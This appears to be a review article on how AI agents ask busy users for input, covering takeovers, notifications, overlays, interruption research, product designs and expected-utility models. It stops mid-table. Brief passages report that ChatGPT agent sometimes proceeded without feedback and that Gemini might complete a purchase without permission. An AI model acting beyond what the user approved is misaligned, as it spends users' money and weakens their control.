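# How software agents should ask users for input: full-screen takeovers, notifications and overlays

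## What an agent asks and where the request appears

A software agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using apps, websites or commands. People give agents tasks so that they can do other work, but many tasks reach a point where the agent needs the user's input. The design problem is how the agent should reach a user who is busy with something else, and how much of the screen it should take up. Researchers in human–computer interaction were working on versions of this problem decades before today's agents existed.

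Suppose a user is writing a report due this afternoon and asks an agent to book a train from Leeds to London for Thursday morning. The agent opens a ticket website, chooses the 8:15 at £48 and fills in the passenger's details. Before it can pay, the fare rises to £71. The 9:45 still costs £52, but the agent can't tell whether that train would make the user late, and the user didn't set a price limit. The agent is at a decision point, a step at which it needs, or may need, information or approval from the user.

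### Informing, querying and requesting approval

The agent can respond to the price rise with three different kinds of message. It can inform the user that the 8:15 now costs £71, which calls for no answer. It can query whether the user wants the 8:15 at £71 or the 9:45 at £52. Or it can request approval by showing the ticket and the price and asking whether it may pay. An agent sends a query when it lacks a fact or a preference, and a request for approval when it has already decided on an action and needs only permission.

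Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, makes the same distinctions, based on his experience building an email assistant at LangChain, which makes tools for agent developers. He calls the three types of message notify, question and review. The assistant flags a contract it cannot sign, asks whether its user wants to go to a conference, and submits a draft email that the user can approve, edit or send back with comments.

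Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) found the same three messages in a more systematic survey, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed eleven agents that operate ordinary screens by clicking and typing, refined their taxonomy of design considerations with eight practitioners, and then checked it against sessions in which 20 people used a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. The taxonomy has 21 subcategories and places the three messages in different categories. Runtime status (running, finished, waiting for input) comes under explaining the agent's activity, ambiguity under the user's command, and permission to proceed under user control. A design team that follows such a scheme could easily build three separate mechanisms that compete for one person's attention.

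A practical way to distinguish an agent's messages is by what happens if the user doesn't respond. Missing a notice that a fare went up may have little effect. If the user doesn't answer a question, the agent has to wait or guess. If the user doesn't answer a request for approval, the agent has to treat that as a no, because proceeding without an answer would mean approval wasn't required.

The right message also depends on what the user delegated. If the user had said "whatever it costs", the agent could have paid £71 and reported it afterwards. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that run alongside other work, describes the unsolved problem of distinguishing missing information that would change the agent's action from choices the agent can make within its task.

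### Takeovers, notifications and overlays

In a foreground takeover, the request or the agent's own activity fills the screen or takes focus, so the user must leave the report to deal with it. *Task Interruption*, by Altmann and Trafton, gives an example from the late 1990s. When Microsoft Word detected what looked like a letter, its software assistant would freeze the keyboard and ask whether the user needed help.

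A background notification, such as a banner in the corner of the screen or a message on the phone, arrives while the agent works out of sight, and the user can answer it later. Because users can put off answering, notifications accumulate. Chase's team first sent its agents' messages through the workplace chat service Slack, and he reports that after a few went unanswered, a backlog grew and it became easy to lose track. The team then built a separate inbox that lists every open request. This is one team's account, in a post that also announces the inbox, but anyone with a busy chat channel will recognize the problem.

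A peripheral overlay is a small display beside or on top of the user's work that shows the agent's state without taking focus. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a situation much like the train booking, in which a user writes a paper while an agent fills in a spreadsheet. A small window stays on top of the user's other windows and shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour. The window is green during normal progress and turns yellow after more than three consecutive failed actions, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when the software pauses the agent.

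Orvlet, the desktop prototype by Jin and colleagues, is even less intrusive. It shows each task as a small pill-shaped label at the edge of the workspace. The label fades to half-transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. The agent's questions also appear at the edge and stay there until the user reads or dismisses them, while the cursor remains in the manuscript.

An agent can show any message through any channel. It could announce a 40-pence price change across the whole screen, or ask for £71 in a small grey label. A single request can also change channel, starting at the edge of the screen and becoming a takeover when the fare is about to expire. Jin and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which questions that can wait stay quietly accessible and time-sensitive decisions get stronger signals.

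### Where the agent works

Arguments about intrusive agents often confuse where the agent works with where its requests appear. An agent can work on the visible screen, which makes it hard for the user to do anything else on the same machine. It can also work out of sight, in a hidden browser or on a remote computer. *AOHP* (2026) describes an open-source operating-system layer that lets agents work out of sight on a phone. Conventional mobile systems tie a running app to the physical display, but AOHP gives the agent lightweight virtual displays, so it can operate an app while the user keeps the real screen.

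Where an agent works and how it asks for input are separate choices. An agent that makes a booking on a virtual display can still cover the user's entire report with a payment dialog, and an agent that works visibly on a second monitor can send its question to the user's phone. Objections to agents occupying the screen while they work are therefore not arguments against a full-screen request for approval. There may also be a good reason to take over the screen for payment, but it doesn't justify occupying the screen for the ten minutes before.

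Chang and colleagues use "foreground" and "background" differently, to describe the user's attention more than the screen. In their usage, an agent is in the foreground when the user is actively watching it and in the background when the user is attending to something else.

Messages do matter more when an agent works out of sight, because the user no longer sees the fare change. In a preliminary study, Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 users of AI tools for text, images and code and interviewed three specialists in agents that operate screens. Twelve participants moved on to other tasks during long or complex jobs, and some kept switching windows to check the tool's progress. One checked constantly, explaining, "I don't want to lose my flow." Most participants were describing chatbots and coding tools, so people may behave somewhat differently with agents that book trains. Still, if an agent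 sends no updates, users have to interrupt their own work to check on it.

The word "takeover" can mean either that the agent takes the screen from the user (a foreground takeover) or that the user takes control from the agent (a user takeover), for instance to type in a card number personally. Liang and colleagues list user takeover as one way of intervening in a running task, along with pausing the agent and reverting to an earlier step. The two kinds of takeover can happen together. For example, a full-screen payment request may end with the user controlling the browser.

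### Blocking and interrupting

A blocking request stops the agent, the user or both until someone answers it. If the agent halts at the payment page while the user keeps writing, the request blocks the agent. A dialog that covers the report blocks the user, even if the agent keeps looking for a hotel. The old Word assistant blocked the user, and the red state in Sidekick blocks the agent. Stopping the agent can also cost the user money, because the £71 fare may rise to £85 before the user replies.

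McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, pointed out that an agent cannot communicate with a busy user without first interrupting the user's other activity. Delegation therefore brings interruptions with it, and what remains open is how to coordinate them. They describe four methods:

- **Immediate:** the agent asks as soon as the fare rises.
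- **Negotiated:** the agent signals that it has a question, and the user decides when to take it.
- **Mediated:** a separate program judges when the user can best be disturbed.
- **Scheduled:** the system holds all questions until an arranged time, such as the top of the hour.

Channel and timing are partly independent. A takeover can wait for a good moment, and a notification can arrive at a terrible one.

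Interruption cost is the time, errors and strain that a request adds to the user's other work. Part of the time is the resumption lag, which runs from the end of the interruption to the first action on the resumed task. If the user approves the fare and then looks at a half-written sentence for four seconds before typing, the lag is four seconds. Altmann and Trafton measured an average resumption lag of 3.8 seconds in a demanding planning task on a computer, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. They called the time between an alert and the start of the new task the interruption lag. This period, such as when a phone is ringing but nobody has answered, gives people a chance to finish a thought.

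Even an interruption of a few seconds can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick found that interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people lost their place in a sequence of steps. Reading a price and clicking a button could easily take that long. Their task depended on keeping one's place, so the effect may be smaller for someone writing prose than for someone reconciling the figures in the report's appendix. McFarlane and Latorella also cite research in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, apparently by making people concentrate, and worsened it on demanding ones.

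An interruption disrupts people less at a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task. For someone writing a report, an agent's question about trains might be less disruptive at the end of a section than in the middle of a sentence.

Users pay less attention to signals and requests that are repeated often. Habituation is a weakening response to a recurring signal. If the overlay turns yellow whenever the ticket website loads slowly, the user stops noticing yellow and may miss a request altogether. Approval fatigue is the decline in careful reading as approval requests pile up. A user who has just approved the cookie settings, the seat and the passenger's name may approve a £71 payment without taking in the amount.

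### Calm technology

The quiet option comes from PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, where Weiser and Brown (1995) described "calm technology". They distinguished the centre of attention from its periphery, meaning whatever people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. A driver who is listening to a passenger, for example, still notices at once when the engine makes an unusual noise. In their account, a calm technology moves easily from the periphery to the centre and back.

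Weiser and Brown's favourite example was the Dangling String, a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic hung from a small ceiling motor wired to the office network. Each bit of passing data made the motor twitch, so the string jerked occasionally when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, loudly enough for people in nearby offices to hear without looking up. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996), a revised version of the essay, argues that once many computers share each person's attention, the machines have to stay out of the way if people are to remain "serene and in control".

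That is a good description of someone running several agents, but the essays give less support to a rule of never interrupting than designers might hope. In the essays, things move both ways between the periphery and the centre, so something that can never reach the centre is not calm. They also state that "Not all technology need be calm." They insist that the individual, not the environment, should be in charge of moving things between centre and periphery, which sounds closest to a negotiated interruption.

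They were also sceptical of screens. They thought on-screen displays of network traffic "do not peripheralize well" because symbols require interpretation, and a peripheral overlay made of text and icons is that sort of display. The string also had an easier job than an agent does, because it showed one continuously varying quantity and never needed an answer. They report that its novelty wore off and it faded into the background, which did no harm. But a light that means "the fare has gone up, please decide" would fail if the user stopped noticing it. An overlay can probably tell the user that a question exists, but choosing between £71 and £52 requires reading, which takes the user's direct attention.

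Jin and colleagues, who build directly on calm technology, identify another difficulty. In open-ended tasks, what the periphery should show depends on the goal and changes as the work proceeds. Their paper offers principles and a prototype but reports no user study, and the essays from PARC rely on examples, so other evidence is needed to establish whether quiet requests work for agents.

### How a request can fail

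A request can interrupt the user unnecessarily. In the train example, the agent might cover the user's report to announce that the fare has risen by 40 pence. The user would have agreed without thinking, and the interruption only makes them lose track of the sentence they were writing. A request can also fail to get a real decision, because the user either misses it or approves it without reading it. The user might overlook the notification among a dozen others while the 8:15 sells out, or click "Pay" to dismiss the dialog and discover on Wednesday night that the ticket was for Friday.

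Reducing one of these failures can worsen another. A more prominent request is harder to miss but more disruptive, and formal models of asking try to quantify this trade-off. Making requests louder and more frequent is the obvious cure for missed ones, but it may teach people to click through them without reading. Asking less is also risky. Jin and colleagues observe that an agent that asks about every ambiguity hands the work of interpretation back to the user, while one that acts on unsupported assumptions risks outcomes that nobody wanted.

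No single kind of evidence covers every part of how agents should ask users for input. Researchers can use models to calculate when asking is worthwhile, but the result is only as good as the assumptions about how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an interruption on speed and errors, but the tasks are usually artificial and participants have little to lose. Studies of security warnings give the most direct evidence on whether people read a message that blocks what they are doing, though a warning about a suspicious website differs from a question about a train the user asked for.

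Experiments with agents are more directly relevant, since researchers can give people the same task and vary only the channel or timing of the request. However, the prototypes may not resemble finished products, and short sessions give participants little time to become habituated to the requests. Usage data from deployed products covers real work over long periods and can show how often people approve what an agent proposes, but a high approval rate could mean either that users approve without reading or that the agent is nearly always right. Interviews can help explain why someone clicked, and an incident report can document the consequences of an unread approval, but neither shows how many other users read the same prompt and refused.

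## How current systems pause and ask

By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft offered agents that work in the background and ask for input through a chat message, a notification or a badge. The companies' help pages and developer guides are good evidence of what designers chose, but they can't show whether users notice the requests or read them before approving.

### Working without taking the screen

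An agent that operates apps needs a screen, and one way to keep the user's own screen free is to give the agent a separate computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. A task in this browser can continue after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone. However, the browser has none of the cookies, saved passwords or logins on the user's device, so the user has to step in more often, to sign in to each site and again whenever a session expires.

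Google keeps the work on the phone. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, sets out four steps:

1. The assistant asks Android for a session covering up to six apps.
2. Android shows a dialog asking whether the assistant may operate those apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant takes screenshots of it, works out what to do next and sends taps, swipes and text.
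4. The assistant hands control to the user for steps such as confirming a transaction. The user can also take control earlier.

Android allows one session at a time, and only preinstalled assistants can start one. The apps use the data already on the phone, so the user will often be signed in, which avoids one drawback of the remote browser.

On a desktop computer, an agent can operate the user's windows without bringing them forward. According to Cua's documentation, its driver first tries to activate a button or field through the accessibility interface, the description of on-screen controls that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. If that doesn't work, the driver sends a click to a position within the window or, for a web page, acts on the page's underlying structure. None of these methods raises the window or moves the user's pointer. Some programs, including games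 and the 3D software Blender, respond only when they are in front. For those, the driver brings the window forward, performs one action and restores the previous app. Each takeover lasts only a moment, but someone typing at that moment could lose a few keystrokes.

OpenAI's tool for operating desktop apps, first released in its Codex coding app, works very differently on Mac and Windows. On a Mac, the agent has its own cursors and can use several apps at once without bringing any of them to the front, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*. *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, an independent blog post from June 2026, reports that the Windows agent occupied the whole desktop session until the task ended, so the user had to steer it from a phone or another computer. The post says this is because the agent has to capture the visible screen. But Cua's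 driver can send input to background windows on Windows too, so the limit probably has more to do with how OpenAI built that version than with what Windows allows.

An agent can also use the screen when nobody else needs it. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows a locked Mac with the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock it. A prominent display causes little disruption here because the user has left the machine.

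When the work is hidden, the user needs a way to look in and take over. In Gemini, Google's AI assistant, tapping "View progress" in the chat or in a notification opens a live view of the virtual phone, where the user can tap "Take control", complete a step personally or stop the task (Google, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*). Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tried the feature with taxi, grocery and coffee orders and found the small preview window so fascinating that he kept watching it instead of doing something else. His experience may reflect a reviewer's first week with the feature more than ordinary use.

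### Five products compared

The table covers ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, and the cloud browser OpenAI now recommends for browser tasks. It also covers Codex on a Mac, Gemini's automation of Android apps, and agents on the Windows 11 taskbar.

| Product | What triggers a request | Where it appears | What it blocks | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Logins, consequential actions, unclear instructions | ChatGPT conversation and virtual browser | The agent; watch mode also tied up the user | The agent went ahead in some cases |
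| ChatGPT cloud browser | New websites, logins, consequential actions, getting stuck | ChatGPT conversation | The agent | The task stays paused |
| Codex on a Mac | New apps, some sensitive or disruptive actions | Codex app, with phone notifications | The agent | The task stays paused |
| Gemini on Android | Logins, payments, messages, changes to details | Chat and notifications | The agent | An unfinished order may stay in the cart |
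| Windows taskbar agents | Missing information, access to files | Badge, notification and floating window | The agent | The agent can't continue |

Booking the train from Leeds through the cloud browser could easily take three requests. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a website for the first time. It then pauses for the user to sign in, possibly with a security code, and again for confirmation before it pays. Users can reduce website requests by letting ChatGPT check each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe. But OpenAI separates website access from approval of consequential actions, so allowing the ticket site doesn't authorise the £71 payment.

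The number of requests also depends on how long an approval lasts. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex asks before using each desktop app, and that a user can choose "Always allow" to stop it asking about that app again. For websites, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, companies can choose whether approvals last for one turn (the work that follows a single user message) or a whole conversation. They can also decide whether staff may save permanent approvals. Shorter approvals limit the damage from one careless click but produce more prompts.

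Google pays more attention to who performs the final step. Gemini asks for confirmation before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address, then does it itself. For passwords, payment details, new accounts and completed purchases, it may pause and ask the user to take control. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) likewise describes an agent that stops just before checkout. The user then sees the shop's own checkout page and might notice, for example, that a ticket is for the wrong day. A confirmation in chat relies more on the agent's summary, which will probably repeat the mistake if the agent has misread the date.

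OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, became part of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users of both to ChatGPT Work. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it asked the user to take over its virtual browser, and it captured no screenshots until the user handed control back. The current cloud browser shows a secure sign-in form instead. A second AI model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the password goes straight to the remote browser without the agent seeing it. Users can still take over the browser, mainly when the agent gets stuck. Filling in a small form is probably easier for a busy user than taking over an unfamiliar browser halfway through a task.

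ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reports that sending an email needed "active supervision" and that the agent refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers. Watch mode was the most demanding of these designs because the user had to keep watching throughout a sensitive task, even when there was nothing to decide. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes no equivalent.

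Anthropic has also reduced how often its agent stops. Claude in Chrome works in a side panel next to the web page. The newer version shares its interface with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for the web and desktop, and defaults to a mode called "Automatically approve". Anthropic says that in this mode Claude pauses only when an action needs the user.

### Badges, bubbles and status bars

Microsoft has put its agents' requests on the taskbar, the strip of icons that Windows users already glance at. Microsoft (2025) presented the design in November as a way for people to work on other tasks while following their agents through badges, notifications and hovering. The first example was Researcher, an agent that compiles reports. Pointing at its icon opens a small card showing its progress. According to All Things How, a site of software instructions, a green tick on the icon means the agent has finished,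 and a yellow exclamation mark means it needs information, clarification or permission to open files. The user answers in a floating window.

The taskbar stays in the same place, and a badge takes up little of it, but a user working in full-screen mode may not see the taskbar at all. In December 2025, Microsoft said it was testing whether an agent's task should have its own icon or share the one for Copilot, the company's AI assistant (Microsoft, 2025). The feature reached Windows' final test channel in April 2026, with support for other companies' agents (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 taskbar agents*, 2026). It is off by default (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11*).

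Google is moving in a similar direction on phones. Gemini's notifications already let users follow a task and alert them when they need to finish it. An example from Google reads "I've prepared your order" and has a button that opens the delivery app. In May 2026, Google previewed Android Halo, which shows an agent's status at the top of whatever screen the user has open. Google's head of Android later told Android Authority that agents would also use this space to ask questions and present results. *Gemini could soon deliver responses through floating chat bubbles on Android* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported in December that Google was also developing, but had not released, bubbles that would let users read a reply and respond without opening the full Gemini app.

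Status bars and floating bubbles are both peripheral overlays, but they suit different messages. A status bar is a thin strip that can show whether an agent is working or waiting. A bubble that opens into a conversation has room for details, such as two train times and their fares, but it covers part of the user's work.

### When nobody answers

ChatGPT agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, proceed automatically if the user didn't provide any, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT. The entry also lists tasks that required the user's input, such as checking out a shopping cart. This distinction makes sense if the agent proceeded without a reply only on questions such as whether the user would prefer an aisle seat.

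With Gemini, an unanswered request usually leaves the work half done. Google warns that if the user doesn't complete an order, the items may stay in the cart. That's sensible for groceries, whose prices probably won't change much by tomorrow, but less helpful for a taxi or train, whose fare may rise in the meantime. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser says that the task pauses for input but mentions no deadline or reminder.

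A paused task is safe only if the user finds out about it. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that the approval button can appear small and low on the screen, with no clear sign that the task has stopped, so the user may come back an hour later to find that nothing has happened. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how often people miss these requests. 9to5Mac reports that the ChatGPT app can alert an iPhone when a Codex task finishes or needs input.

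The makers' safety advice is hard to reconcile with the idea of leaving an agent to work alone. Google calls monitoring tasks "the most important way to protect against risk" when Gemini automates apps, and warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. It also warns that Gemini might ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. OpenAI tells Codex users to stay present for payments and for changes to account or security settings. A user who followed all this advice would save little time by delegating. In practice, the companies leave users to work out which parts of a background task to watch.

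### How phones limit prominence

Agents on phones must also follow the operating system's rules on how forcefully an app may interrupt the user. An Android app can attach a "full-screen intent" to a notification, which lets it fill the screen of a locked phone as an incoming call does. If someone is using the phone, Android may show a banner at the top of the screen instead. Since Android 14, released in 2023, Google has reserved full-screen intents for apps whose main purpose is calls or alarms. Its app store withdraws the permission from other apps by default, but users can grant it in the phone's settings.

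An ordinary agent app that needs user input about a train fare wouldn't qualify. Its developer would have to use a normal notification or persuade the user to change a setting. The dialog for allowing Gemini to operate an app is different because Android itself displays it.

Apple has sorted notifications into four interruption levels since iOS 15 in 2021. A passive notification joins the list without lighting up the screen or making a sound. An active notification, the default, lights up the screen and can make a sound. A time-sensitive notification can also get through Focus, the setting that holds back notifications while someone works or sleeps. A critical alert can sound even on a muted phone, and developers need Apple's approval to send one. Users can turn off time-sensitive notifications for any app that abuses them.

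Under Apple's scheme, a fare rise of 40 pence would suit a passive notification, and a fare about to expire could justify a time-sensitive one. Both companies' rules are mainly about urgency, though, and neither system has a category for the many approvals that are important but not urgent. For example, a request to delete a folder of old photographs could wait until the evening, but the user should read it carefully.

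### Research prototypes

Researchers have concentrated on making it easier to return to a task. In *DroidRetriever*, Bian, Song and colleagues (2026) present an agent that gathers information from several phone apps. They criticise earlier systems, including Operator, for showing their work as a conversation or a video replay, so anyone taking over has to piece together what happened. DroidRetriever has a dashboard that lists each part of the task and maps the screens the agent has visited. If the agent reaches a login page or a risky screen, it pauses, vibrates the phone and explains why it stopped. The user deals with the problem and taps "Back to Auto" to return control to the agent.

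Approval requests could also give users more information than they usually do. *AOHP*, the experimental version of Android with virtual displays for agents, lets agents search several shops at once but requires explicit confirmation for a purchase. When an action involves private data, the system can tell the user where the data came from, why the agent needs it, where it would go and what would happen as a result. The agent receives only a placeholder for a card number. After approval, a trusted part of the system can fill in the real number, so the user doesn't have to take over the browser to hide the number from the agent.

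*Calm Agent*, from November 2026, goes furthest in keeping requests out of the way. Its desktop prototype, Orvlet, lets the user start or revise a task in words, adjust it with buttons, or check its state. If the agent lacks essential information, Orvlet marks the task as needing input and asks at the edge of the workspace without moving the cursor. When a dialog takes the cursor, the user's next keystrokes go into it, so pressing Enter may answer a question the user hasn't read. Orvlet also keeps each question and reply with its task, so the user doesn't have to search an old conversation for the context.

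Jin and colleagues distinguish this from AgentLens, a phone prototype that chooses how much of an app to show when the agent needs help. They want users to be able to return to a task at any time, even when the agent has no question. But their paper reports no user evaluation, and its examples carry little risk. They are background music, clocks and countdowns, a count of a software project's followers, and share prices, and none requires the user to approve a payment or anything else that would be hard to undo.

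Orvlet's labels pile up when someone runs several tasks at once. Requests that are reasonable individually may arrive together or interrupt the user one after another. Grouping them would reduce interruptions but could delay an urgent decision, while giving one task priority makes the others easier to overlook. The software also can't safely learn from unanswered notifications, because the user may not have seen them.

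## Models of when asking is worth the interruption

Today's products ask for input at points their makers picked in advance, such as logins, payments and new websites. Researchers have tried to calculate when to ask from how likely the agent is to be wrong and how bad each outcome would be for the user. Most of these calculations are simple, and they show what a designer would need to know about people.

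### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that an agent unsure what its user wants should act, ask or do nothing, depending on which option has the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Later work still starts from this rule.

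Horvitz's LookOut program read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It opened a filled-in appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was moderate, and did nothing if it was low.

In the train example, let *p* be the probability that the user would pay £71 for the 8:15. The values below are invented and use a scale where 1 is the best outcome.

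| Agent's choice | User would pay £71 | User would not |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected utility is *p* for buying, 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) for asking, and 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best until *p* reaches about 17%, asking is best from there to 87.5%, and buying is best above that. Asking isn't the best choice in either column, because an agent that knew the user's wishes would just follow them. It is best in the middle range because its utility never falls below 0.7, while buying can yield 0 and doing nothing 0.4.

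The thresholds depend on the situation. If a wrong ticket were much worse, say −5 on the same scale, the agent would have to be about 98% sure before buying without asking. If the user is concentrating on a difficult paragraph, and this lowers both values for asking by 0.1, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to between 33% and 75%. Raising the penalty for interruptions without changing anything else therefore makes the agent drop more purchases that the user wanted and make more purchases without permission.

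Horvitz discusses similar shifts in how confident an agent should be before it acts. It should be more confident when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted action does more harm then. It can be less confident on a larger screen, where an unwanted window covers less of the user's work, or when the user is rushed and loses more if the agent fails to help.

LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz measured how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar. This time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off, and he used the curve to set LookOut's delay. If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated assistant waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the program estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

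The rule assumes that someone can assign a value to each outcome, though LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. It also assumes that users answer questions truthfully, and has no term for a user who clicks "Yes" just to dismiss the question.

### Adding the channel

Horvitz's rule includes only one way to ask. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013, originally 1999) distinguishes between kinds of alert. Its method rates how disruptive each kind is in each state of attention, such as focused writing or casual browsing, and weights the ratings by the probability that the user is in that state. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel judged that a notice that covers the centre of the user's work and needs dismissing is more disruptive than one that appears and vanishes by itself.

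In one model, the benefit of an alert is the loss it prevents between now and the next time the user would have checked their messages anyway. The system should send the alert if this benefit outweighs the disruption. Even an important notification may add little for someone who glances at the agent every two minutes.

Horvitz and colleagues tested the part of their program that estimates urgency. One of them rated 200 of his own emails, and the program's ratings correlated with his at 0.9. The designers relied on their own assessments of how disruptive an interruption would be.

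The same approach can compare a foreground takeover with a background notification. The illustration that follows uses invented numbers and measures everything in minutes of the user's time. A request through a given channel costs

*a* + *wd* + *mL*

where:

- *a* is the attention that the request takes, including the time to get back to work;
- *d* is the delay before the user answers, and *w* is the cost of each minute of delay;
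- *m* is the probability that no considered answer comes, because the user misses the request or approves it unread, in which case the agent goes ahead;
- *L* is the expected loss if the agent goes ahead without a considered answer.

*L* is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is a 20% chance that the user would reject the £71 ticket, and a wrong ticket is as bad as losing 50 minutes, *L* is 10 minutes.

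Suppose a takeover takes 3 minutes of attention, causes no delay and fails to get a considered answer 2% of the time. A notification takes 1 minute of attention, causes 1 minute's worth of delay and fails 5% of the time. Acting without asking causes a loss of *L*.

| Expected loss (*L*) | Act unasked | Notification: 2 + 0.05*L* | Takeover: 3 + 0.02*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | **1.0** | 2.05 | 3.02 |
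| 10 minutes | 10.0 | **2.5** | 3.2 |
| 100 minutes | 100.0 | 7.0 | **5.0** |

Acting without asking is best when *L* is below about 2.1 minutes, a notification is best from there to about 33 minutes, and a takeover is best above that. On these numbers, a takeover would be wrong for a 40-pence fare rise and for most questions about seats, but right for a large payment that the user can't get back.

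The upper threshold is very sensitive to how carefully people read takeovers. Before counting mistakes, a takeover takes one minute more than a notification, so it is worthwhile only if more considered answers save more than that minute. If users approved 4% of takeovers unread instead of 2%, the takeover would be better only when *L* is above 100 minutes. At 5%, the same rate at which they miss notifications, it would take one minute more than the notification at every value of *L*. High stakes therefore justify a takeover only if the designer also has evidence that people read a full-screen request more carefully than a small one.

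Urgency is a separate reason to use a takeover. If the fare is about to expire and the delay is as bad as losing 3 minutes instead of 1, the takeover becomes the best option whenever *L* is above roughly 3, even if people read both kinds of request equally badly.

The example also depends on what the agent does when it gets no answer. If it treats silence as a refusal, a user who misses the notification gets no ticket, while a user who approves a takeover without reading it still gets the wrong one. Suppose that having no ticket loses the user 20 minutes and buying the wrong one loses an expected 100. The expected loss is then 3 minutes for the notification and 5 for the takeover. The notification's figure is slightly too low, since some users will approve notifications unread too, but a safe default clearly weakens the case for taking over the screen.

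Experiments on interrupted work can supply better values for *a*, and approval records from deployed agents can do the same for *m*. Both values probably change over time. Habituation and approval fatigue raise *m* as requests accumulate, so the tenth takeover of the afternoon may be worth much less than the first.

### Recognising that the user is needed

All these rules depend on the agent noticing that it lacks something only the user can supply. Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, tested whether models could do this on a phone. The Google researchers took recordings of people carrying out tasks in Android apps and hired two professional annotators to imagine operating the phone for a stranger. The annotators marked the first step at which they would have to contact the user, wrote the message, and rated from 1 to 5 how necessary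 the message was.

In one recording, the user wants a train from London to Brighton. At the fourth step, the annotator asks which London station the user wants to leave from, which is clearly worth asking. A question about whether to save a file in the default downloads folder got the lowest rating.

The dataset has 772 recordings from more than 250 apps. About 27.5% of the recordings needed a message to the user, but only 6% of the individual steps did, so an agent has to proceed without messaging the user most of the time. In a sample of 100 messages, 89 asked for information, 7 asked for confirmation, and 4 reported that the task was impossible. Most of the requests for information offered a fixed set of choices, such as stations or shoe sizes, which would fit in a notification with a few buttons.

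Two annotators who marked the same 200 recordings only partly agreed on which steps needed a message. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some users mind questions more than others, so there may be no single correct threshold for asking that an agent could learn.

Google's Gemini 1.5, the model tested, did badly. One of its two best versions, which used screenshots and a text description of the screen, caught 62% of the moments that needed a message, but only 16% of its questions were necessary, or about five needless questions for every useful one. These results are from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. The dataset also leaves out confirmations that a company's policy requires, such as approval before any payment. It includes no real users, so it can't show how much the needless questions would have annoyed them.

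### Early and late answers

An answer is worth less if the agent has already done the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly its value falls. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took. For comparison, they also ran each task with complete instructions and with the information missing throughout. The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs, so the results show what an answer is worth at each point, regardless of whether the agent would have asked.

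The experiment covered 84 task versions, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of cases where the agent succeeded at least once in three tries. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told what to produce, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use.

| Missing information | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
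| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

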